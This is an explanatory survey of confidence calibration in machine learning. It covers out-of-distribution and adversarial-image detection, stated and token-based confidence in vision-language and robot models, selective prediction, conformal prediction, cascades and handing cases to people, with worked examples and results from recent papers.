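Detection can also fail on oddities that stand out to a person, because these may hardly affect the features the network uses. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compared detection of marks that resembled the part of the image the network relies on with detection of marks that did not. A nearest-neighbour method detected ink marks with an AUROC of 83.7% when they resembled that part, but only 62.1% when they did not.

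### Images altered on purpose

Small, deliberate changes to an image that a person would barely notice can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the last row of the table above, the ordinary network's average confidence on such images was 1.000, higher than on genuine test images. Using its confidence to detect the altered images gave an AUROC of 0.034, far worse than guessing, so a human reviewing its least confident answers would mostly have seen genuine images.

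An uncertainty score is computed from the image, so an attacker can change the image to manipulate the score. The network trained on plain noise gave ordinary noise the lowest possible confidence, 0.100, but its average confidence rose to 0.985 when Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to the noise that would raise it. A test on random noise alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

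Training on altered noise kept confidence at 0.112 under the same kind of search. It also lowered average confidence on deliberately altered test images to 0.633, although the network had never trained on such images. But many of these images still got higher confidence than genuine photographs, and the AUROC for detecting them was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

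## Confidence in models that answer in words or move robots

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Unlike an image classifier, it has no fixed list of answers among which to divide the probability. It gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. If the $T$ tokens of an answer had the probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_T$ when the model chose them, the probability of the whole answer is

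$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T$$

This product can be low even when the model has little uncertainty about the facts, because the probability is split among different wordings. Suppose the model gives "a plastic bag" a probability of 0.4, "a carrier bag" 0.3 and "a shopping bag" 0.2. The total for some kind of bag is 0.9, but the most likely answer has a probability of only 0.4. Longer answers also get lower probabilities. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of 0.60. The geometric mean, $P(\text{answer})^{1/T}$, removes the effect of length and gives 0.95 here, but it does not add up the probabilities of different wordings.

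It can also be hard to decide whether a written answer is correct, since a description may get the object right and its colour wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the usual calibration measures need only a confidence level for each answer and whether it was right or wrong. Answers to multiple-choice, maths and coding tests can be marked right or wrong, but researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for open-ended writing.

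A robot succeeds or fails at a task only after many motor commands, so a single command, such as moving the arm two centimetres to the left, is neither right nor wrong by itself.

### Four ways to read a confidence

Token probabilities take no extra computation, but they are unavailable for many commercial models. They also measure confidence in a particular wording. One variant avoids this second problem by asking the model whether its own answer is true and reading the probability of the token "true".

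An engineer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is called verbalized confidence. This works with any model that follows instructions, and the percentage is often the only number a user sees. But the percentage depends on how the engineer phrases the request, and the model may have learned to write "95%" because such numbers are common in its training text.

Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated samples avoids both problems. If a model answers the same question ten times and seven answers mean "bag", the confidence is 0.7. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues proposed grouping the answers by meaning, so that "plastic bag" and "carrier bag" count as one. However, ten samples take ten times the computation of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

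A trained probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal signals to predict whether the answer is right. It needs access to those signals and a set of labelled answers to learn from, and it may fail on questions unlike those in its training data.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated percentages are not, and vice versa. A calibration figure for a language model therefore means little unless the researchers say which of the two they used.

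### Two small models and a threshold

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, measured token confidence in two models small enough to run on local devices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) has about 7.6 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M (2025) has about half a billion. Both answered 2,000 VQAv2 questions about photographs and captioned 2,000 COCO photographs. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

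| Model | Task | Correct | ECE | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VQAv2 | 55.6% | 0.443 | All above 0.9, mean 0.999 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | VQAv2 | 47.8% | 0.228 | Spread out, mostly too high |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO | 91.0% | 0.087 | All above 0.9 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | COCO | 92.2% | 0.431 | Mostly 0.37 to 0.63 |

A system that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a person would accept all 2,000 of Qwen's answers on VQAv2, including about 890 wrong ones. Recalibration could replace 0.999 with 0.556 and bring the expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero, but the system would then send every answer to a person. Erol concludes that this confidence is useless for filtering. The evidence doesn't quite prove that, because answers at 0.9990 and 0.9999 fall into the same group and might still differ in accuracy.

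The same threshold would reject nearly all of SmolVLM2's captions, although Erol counted 92.2% of them as correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would let most captions through, but it would also let through many wrong answers on VQAv2, where the model is overconfident. Neither model has one threshold that suits both tasks.

The underconfidence on COCO is probably exaggerated. Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared at least one content word with the reference caption, so the true accuracy may be much lower than 92.2%. Captions can also be worded in many ways, which lowers the token probabilities whether or not the model recognizes the scene. Qwen's near-certainty may come partly from the short answers on VQAv2. The two models differ in size, precision and design, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

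### What training after pretraining does

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer.

The first stage minimizes negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. Reinforcement learning rewards only the response. Suppose the right answer to a set of similar questions is "bag" 60% of the time and "pedestrian" 40% of the time. Minimizing NLL pushes the probabilities towards 0.6 and 0.4. But if each right answer earns one point, the model scores highest by always answering "bag", so reinforcement learning pushes that probability towards 1. Developers usually limit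 this effect by penalizing large departures from the original model.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that tuned models assign an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

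*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the original and chat versions of Llama 2 (2023). The original was already well calibrated on each wording of a question, so combining its answers to several wordings helped little. The chat version's answers changed more when the question was reworded, which is evidence that the later training tied them more closely to particular phrases.

The choice of reward affects calibration more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and reported better calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most ordinary benchmarks instead encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a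 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

### Stated confidence in recent frontier models

Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (all 2026), and found no calibration results. They describe their check as an illustration, not a full survey. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) included calibration results. Scale AI calculates a calibration error from the models' stated confidence for its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, but ranks the models by accuracy.

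Most available figures come from independent tests that ask for a percentage. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions without images. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Some of the Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

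| Model or person | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort (2025) | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort (2025) | 0.141 |
| Random guesses stated at 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so not every model is overconfident.

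The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which favours the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of 0.143, so varying its confidence improved the score by only 0.040. The volunteer was right on 70.5%, for which a constant confidence would score 0.208, and varying it improved the score by 0.103. On these questions, the volunteer was much better than Gemini at judging which answers to doubt, though one person with internet access and a minute per question is a limited human baseline.

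Results on other tasks are less favourable. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but 21 were wrong. Claude Fable 5 (2026) spread its answers over more levels of confidence.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and found none of them well calibrated overall. The best three, GPT-5.2 (2025), Gemini 3.1 (2026) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), had ECEs of 0.12 to 0.13, but GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 at its highest confidence level. On a different task, the later GPT-5.6 Sol was off by about 16 points at the top of its range, so a good result for one model on one task is weak evidence about other models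 and tasks.

### Training separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A vision-language model can misread the image, or read it correctly and then reason badly. A single percentage does not distinguish the two. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to describe the image and state a visual confidence, then reason and state a second confidence. The harmonic mean combines them:

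$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean of two confidences stays closer to the lower one than the ordinary average does. With a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

The training uses reinforcement learning, but its reward includes the confidence as well as the answer. In its basic form, which Damani and colleagues introduced for text models in 2025, the reward is

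$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and a confidence of 1 earns only 0.20. The model therefore does best by being accurate and reporting its accuracy honestly.

The visual confidence needs its own training signal, and nobody has labelled whether each description is right. Xiao and colleagues hide 80% of the image patches and measure how much the model's token probabilities for the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image and not on what such images usually contain. They combine this with the entropy of the token probabilities:

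$$S_{\text{vis}} = \log(\text{change when patches are hidden}) - \log(\text{entropy})$$

The score is high when the description depends on the image and the model's uncertainty about each token is low. Training rescales this score to between 0 and 1 and rewards visual confidence that is close to the result. It also penalizes visually uncertain tokens more heavily when the answer is worse than the model's other attempts at the question.

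Averaged over 13 collections of visual questions, the results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL (2025) were:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| 4B | Best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| 4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| 8B | Original | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| 8B | Best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
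| 8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The original models' stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right from wrong answers, so the gain in AUROC matters as much as the drop in ECE. Splitting the confidence in two barely helped by itself, lowering the 4B model's ECE from 0.167 with the best earlier method to 0.164. Adding the visual signal lowered it to 0.121, and the extra penalty lowered it to 0.098.

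The visual signal is an imperfect substitute for a label. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) judged 1,500 descriptions, the signal separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Still, the trained model's confidence responds to missing images. On one set of maths questions, removing the images lowered its average from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70.

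### Whether the confidence depends on the reasoning

A stated confidence that comes after several paragraphs of reasoning looks like a judgement of that reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether it is one. They replaced the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer with an alternative, kept everything else fixed and asked for the confidence again. The table gives the share of replacements that hardly changed the confidence of the 4B model on four collections of maths questions:

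| Part replaced | Original | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

They also blocked the model's access to its own written reasoning. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. After VL-Calibration, average confidence was higher with the reasoning hidden than with it visible, by 0.012 for the 4B model and 0.018 for the 8B model. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" did not consistently lower confidence.

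The result for answers is the hardest to defend, because two incompatible answers to one question cannot both have a 90% chance of being right. A model that assigns 90% to each is wrong about at least one. The other replacements are less clear-cut. The model still receives the image, and it may be right to ignore a false description of it. A fully hidden text is also unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's confidence in that case may be arbitrary.

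The comparison between the two columns is somewhat biased against VL-Calibration. The original model outputs one confidence, while the trained model outputs two, and Yang and colleagues averaged the changes in both. Replacing the reasoning should not change the visual confidence, so the average change will tend to be smaller even if the reasoning confidence responds properly.

The confidence could still be informative despite these results. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. If it recognizes the type of question and states 0.9 or 0.5 accordingly, it is perfectly calibrated without using its reasoning. Its confidence would help a user choose which questions to give it, but wouldn't show which of the hard questions it had just got wrong. A low ECE would not reveal this limitation. Yang and colleagues studied small models on mostly mathematical tasks, and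 the second model they checked, InternVL3.5-8B (2025), also contains a Qwen language model. Larger models may make more use of their reasoning.

### Robots that act on instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the rack" and outputs motor commands. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines such a model as calibrated if its confidence matches how often the robot completes the task, so the robot should succeed in 80% of the trials in which the model's confidence is 0.8.

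Most ways of measuring a language model's confidence do not suit robots. Current robot models cannot reliably answer questions about their own confidence, and a robot cannot repeat an irreversible action, such as dropping a glass, to see how often it fails. Zollo and Zemel therefore used token probabilities. OpenVLA (2024) outputs one token for each of seven parts of a movement, such as a shift along one axis or the closing of the gripper. The confidence is the average probability of these seven tokens, usually measured before the robot moves. Another option is a probe that reads the robot model's internal signals, as in the failure detector SAFE (2025).

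Training doesn't ensure that the probability of the next movement equals the chance of finishing the task, so the match has to be tested. Zollo and Zemel ran four models in the LIBERO simulator, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. OpenVLA had an ECE of 0.060 on a set where it succeeded in 88% of trials, but 0.381 on a harder set where it succeeded in 53%. UniVLA (2025) had an ECE of 0.162 on one set even though it succeeded in 97.2% of trials. With so few failures, nearly all of that error must be underconfidence.

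For OpenVLA, calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through the task, when confidence also differed most between successful and failed trials. After that, the error levelled off or rose again. A robot that has knocked over the bottle may have high confidence in its next movement even though the task has already failed. Averaging confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better, but left confidence far too high in failed trials. The timing result would be hard to apply directly because the researchers measured progress by each trial's final length, which isn't known while the robot is working.

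The researchers' first remedy is a prompt ensemble. They used GPT-4o-mini (2024) to generate 20 rewordings of each instruction and averaged the robot model's confidence over them. The robot still followed the original instruction.

| Model and task set | Success | ECE | ECE with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.036 |
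| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA (2025), Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct (2025), Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 | 0.114 |

The method clearly helped OpenVLA but made little difference to the ECE of the other three. The rewordings often led OpenVLA to propose a different first movement. Depending on the task set, all six motion tokens matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, so the average is better understood as a measure of how familiar the situation is than as confidence in the movement the robot makes.

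The second remedy, action-wise Platt scaling, corrects each part of the movement separately. If $p_d$ is the probability of the chosen token for part $d$, and there are $D$ parts, the corrected confidence is

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \sigma(\alpha_d\, p_d + \beta_d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Ordinary Platt scaling fits one pair of numbers to the average, while this version fits a pair for each part, or 14 numbers for seven parts. The extra numbers help because some parts had twice the calibration error of others. Opening or closing the gripper occurs in almost every training example, for instance, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare. Fitted on 100 trials and tested on the other 400, the method lowered ECE by up to almost 20% compared with the ordinary version, without changing the robot's movements.

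All of these trials took place in simulation, with models fine-tuned on the same kinds of task. Real robots also have worn motors and delays, and work in unfamiliar rooms. Measuring their calibration as thoroughly would take thousands of physical trials. Some newer robot models generate smooth movements without tokens, so they have no token probabilities to average and would need another way to estimate confidence.

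## Deciding when to act, abstain or hand over

The 1% braking threshold used earlier comes from comparing the average costs of driving on and stopping. Suppose that hitting an obstacle costs a car 99 units, stopping for nothing costs 1, and a correct choice costs nothing. If the probability of an obstacle is $p$, driving on costs $99p$ on average and stopping costs $1-p$. Stopping is cheaper when

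$$99p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.01$$

This rule works only if the probability is right. Suppose the network gives an obstacle a probability of 0.005 in each of 10,000 scenes, so the car never stops. If the network is calibrated, 50 scenes contain obstacles, and driving on produces a total loss of 4,950, about half the loss from always stopping. But if the true rate is 0.05, 500 scenes contain obstacles, and driving on produces a loss of 49,500, compared with 9,500 for always stopping. The calibration error in the second case is 0.045, which is lower than that of many image classifiers.

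A calibration error doesn't change the decision if the predicted and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. If the car stops whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 0.01, it stops even if the network predicts 0.2 when the true rate is 0.05. Engineers therefore need to check calibration near the threshold, which is difficult when the threshold is this low. In 1,000 scenes that each have a 0.01 probability of an obstacle, only about ten would contain one, give or take three.

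### Abstaining

A system can also leave a case to a person or a slower model. Suppose a wrong label carries a loss of 10, and asking a person who is always right carries a loss of 1. Answering with confidence $p$ has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$, so the system should answer only if its confidence exceeds 0.9. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Chow with establishing this kind of rule in 1970.

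The camera network tested earlier gave 50 answers with confidence 0.95, 30 with 0.75 and 20 with 0.55. Under this rule, the system keeps the first 50, of which 6 are wrong, and hands over the other 50. The total cost is 110, with 60 from the errors and 50 from the handovers. Recalibration lowers the first group's confidence to 0.88, so the system hands over all 100 answers and the total cost falls to 100.

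Selective prediction is the general name for answering only above a confidence threshold. For the camera network, the risk–coverage curve has three points:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Share answered | Error rate | Error rate with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 24% | 24% |

Recalibration changes the confidences in the first column but none of the error rates, because the groups stay in the same order. An engineer who chooses the threshold by counting errors on labelled images therefore needs only a good ranking. Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated directly from how harmful each outcome is, as 0.9 was. It is especially useful when the harm varies. A missed obstacle is worse at motorway speed than at walking pace, so the two speeds need different thresholds, but the same calibrated probability works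 with both.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses two models that predict share prices to illustrate the difference between calibration and the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B is right 40% of the time and reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model B has an ECE of 0.4, but an investor who ignores its predictions with 0.4 confidence never makes a bad trade. She can't use model A's confidence to avoid the 5% of its predictions that are wrong, because it is the same for every prediction.

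The last column of the table shows a perfect ranking, which would put all 76 right answers before the 24 wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this ideal as a reference in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They prove that a network's distance from it is at most the sum of several parts, including ambiguity in the images, the limits of the model and mistakes in the ranking. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order cannot reduce the ranking part.

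### Selective prediction on ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed early on that a softmax threshold works fairly well on ImageNet. Their system cut its error rate to 2% by answering only 60% of the images, with an answer counted as right if the true class was among its top five guesses.

Galil and colleagues then compared 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries. The best Vision Transformer (ViT) reached 99% top-1 accuracy when it answered 47% of the images, and 95% when it answered 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with high overall accuracy, could not reach 95% at any confidence threshold, because some of its most confident answers were wrong.

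Some ViTs outperformed every other design on both ranking and calibration, but ViTs trained with other recipes did not. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, improved both properties more than any other training method tested. Monte Carlo dropout consistently made selective prediction worse.

Networks that ranked their answers better were not always better calibrated. Among 33 ResNets, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE (a rank correlation of −0.74), but among 28 networks of a transformer family called XCiT, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a higher ECE, meaning worse calibration (a correlation of +0.76).

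Later work changed the picture of EfficientNet-V2-XL. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, showed that much of the problem lay in how engineers computed its confidence. They subtract the mean from each image's logits, divide the logits by their overall size and use the largest result as the confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar{z}}{\lVert z - \bar{z} \rVert_p}$$

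The number $p$ determines how the formula measures size, and the engineer tunes it on labelled images. With $p = 2$, size is the ordinary length of a vector. If one image has logits (3, −1.5, −1.5) and another has (10, 5, −15), softmax gives them confidences of 0.978 and 0.993, so it ranks the second higher. The new score ranks the first higher, at 0.82 against 0.53, because the second image's two highest logits are relatively close and its high softmax confidence came from the size of its logits.

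With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could answer 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate, a rate it could not reach before at any threshold. The best ViT could answer 61.9% using ordinary softmax confidence. Across 84 classifiers, Cattelan and Silva found that after such tuning, accuracy almost entirely determined how well a network performed selective prediction. The large differences between designs in the earlier study are therefore weaker evidence about what the networks had learned than they seemed.

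Researchers disagree about how much temperature scaling helps. Galil and colleagues found that it improved AUROC for most models, while Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100 it improved calibration but left selective prediction largely unchanged. The fitted temperatures may explain the difference. In Galil and colleagues' larger study, the models that benefited mostly had temperatures below 1, meaning they had been underconfident, and models with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. Ensembles of five networks helped most in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, because averaging can change how the answers are ranked. The networks fell further short of a perfect ranking as the researchers distorted the images more.

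### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold tested on a few labelled images may look safe only by chance. If a system makes no errors on 200 accepted images, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% (with 95% confidence). Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely, so this upper limit has to rise, to 4.3% after the simplest correction for trying 315 thresholds.

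*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied this correction to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. Using 1,000 labelled images and a maximum error rate of 5%, the best rule accepted 84.8% of the test images, of which the classifier got 2.05% wrong. The error rate was below 5% because guaranteeing that limit requires a stricter threshold. Adding a measure of how far each image's features were from its predicted class made the ranking worse, and with only 250 labelled images, no threshold on the combined score could meet the 5% limit. These results come from a single training run of one network, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence against distance measures.

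### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a system can give several answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. This probability is called coverage, but in selective prediction, coverage means the share of inputs the system answers.

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained network and $n$ labelled images that it has not seen. It works as follows:

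1. Give each labelled image a score that is high when the network did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the true class.
2. Choose the allowed miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest and rounding the position up.
3. For a new image, include every class whose score would be at most $\hat{q}$.

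Suppose nine labelled images have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.93. For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.80 and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.20. The earlier shape, with probabilities of 0.66 for "bag", 0.24 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for "cone", gets {bag, pedestrian}. A clearer image with 0.95 for "bag" gets {bag}. For 90% coverage, the threshold is 0.93, and the first shape's set grows to all three classes. For 95%, the position would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so every set has to include every class.

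*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof that

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a new image $X$ and $Y$ is its true class. The proof needs only one assumption, that the labelled images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the ten scores, so it is among the lowest eight at least 80% of the time.

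The sets can be valid even if the network is neither calibrated nor accurate. If it is often confidently wrong, many labelled images have scores near 1, so the threshold rises and the sets get larger. They can then be too large to be useful. A set of all the classes, for example, always contains the right one but doesn't narrow down the answer.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% coverage is an average over both new images and possible sets of labelled images. A system's coverage typically varies from one labelled set to another by about 12 percentage points when each set has nine images, and by about 1.3 points when each has 999. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) addresses this with full conformal prediction, which uses the labelled data more efficiently because it does not need to split them.

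Average coverage also doesn't ensure coverage for each kind of input. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of the patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still average about 90%. In the paper's test on skin images, the prediction sets contained the true class too often for harmless moles and too rarely for every other class, including melanoma, although overall coverage met the target.

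*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage for every individual input is the trivial one of including every class. Researchers therefore aim for coverage within chosen groups. The simplest approach is to compute a separate threshold for each group or class. For example, if the car's engineers compute a threshold from pedestrians alone, with a miss rate of 1%, the set will include "pedestrian" for at least 99% of pedestrians on average.

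Separate thresholds need enough labelled data for each group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested forecasts of Alzheimer's progression. In one comparison, a single threshold gave too little coverage for 44% of the high-risk subgroups, while separate thresholds gave too little for 71%, because those for rare groups were unreliable. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, add that separate thresholds may require sensitive information about patients, and that protecting the most difficult group can enlarge everyone's prediction sets. Their method, which uses random groupings, reduced the differences in coverage without producing larger sets than existing methods.

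A method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès instead fits one threshold that varies with the input. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) writes the set as

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x, y) \le \Phi(x)^\top \hat{\beta}\,\}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\Phi(x)$ lists properties of the input, such as whether it belongs to each group, and $\hat{\beta}$ contains the fitted weights. The groups can overlap, so an image can count as both "dusk" and "pedestrian". In the Alzheimer's study, this method restored coverage in the high-risk subgroups, but it cannot ensure coverage for groups that the engineer did not list.

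### Conformal prediction after a shift

Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If the nine labelled images come mostly from daylight, the threshold may be too low at dusk. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction in 2019 that counts each labelled image according to how common such images are in the new conditions:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the new conditions}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the labelled data}}$$

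Suppose the three images with the highest scores were taken at dusk, and dusk makes up two-thirds of the new conditions instead of one-third. Each dusk image now counts as 2 and each daylight image as 0.5. These weights add up to 9, and a new dusk image brings the total to 11, 80% of which is 8.8. The weights of the images with scores up to 0.80 add up to only 7, so the threshold rises to 0.93 and the sets get larger.

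*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that this guarantee is exact only if the weights are known. Engineers normally have to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) does. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) derive limits on the true failure rate that account for errors in the estimated weights. In their tests, the failure rate stayed close to the target where methods that ignored the shift failed.

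The correction also assumes that images which look the same have the same chance of belonging to each class before and after the shift. It cannot help with kinds of image missing from the labelled data, because it only reweights the examples in that data.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving more weight to recent scores when conditions change gradually. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the network's own predictions as labels when the new images have none. On handwritten digits and two collections of small photographs, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

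### Cascades

In a cascade, a small model processes every input and passes some of them to a larger one. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per image, the large one uses 10, and the small one passes on 30% of the images, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per image, compared with 10 for the large model alone.

When a small model has low confidence, calling a large one does not always help, since the large one may do no better on a hopelessly blurred image. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how much the large model would help. They run both models on labelled data, group the inputs by the small model's confidence and calculate the average difference between the two models' confidences in each group. The system then assigns each new input to a group by the small model's confidence, and calls the large model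 only if that group's average difference is large.

Calibration matters here because the method compares the confidences of two models. Suppose that in one group the small model's confidence is 0.6 and the large model's is 0.95, but their accuracies are 0.6 and 0.65. Without recalibration, the large model would seem to be 35 points more accurate when it is only 5 points more accurate, and the system would waste computation on that group.

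On ImageNet, recalibration made almost no difference because the small model was already well calibrated. It helped consistently on five language benchmarks covering code, maths and general knowledge. On these, the system chose between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models (2024). The choice of recalibration method mattered little.

Hao and colleagues summarize performance at different budgets with a measure on which random routing scores 0.5. Their ImageNet cascade scored 0.80 on ordinary images. On the most severely distorted images, the score fell to 0.64 with noise, 0.60 with motion blur and 0.54 with fog, so in heavy fog, using the small model's confidence to choose which images to pass on was barely better than choosing at random.

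They also report that combining two medium-sized networks, each about 82% accurate, raised accuracy to up to 90%. This claim needs independent confirmation, because reaching 90% would require both networks to be wrong on the same image at most 10% of the time and the routing to choose correctly in nearly every disagreement.

### Handing cases to people

The earlier calculation assumed that the person is always right. But a system hands over its hardest cases, which may be hard for people too. The camera network got 11 of its 20 least confident answers right. A person who gets 14 of them right would raise the total number of correct answers from 76 to 79 out of 100, but one who gets 9 right would lower it to 74. Whether deferral helps depends on how accurate people are on the cases they receive, not on their average accuracy.

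Many systems show people a suggestion with a confidence score and let them decide. Several experiments have tested whether people use the score well, but they do not directly measure the benefit of handing over only the doubtful cases.

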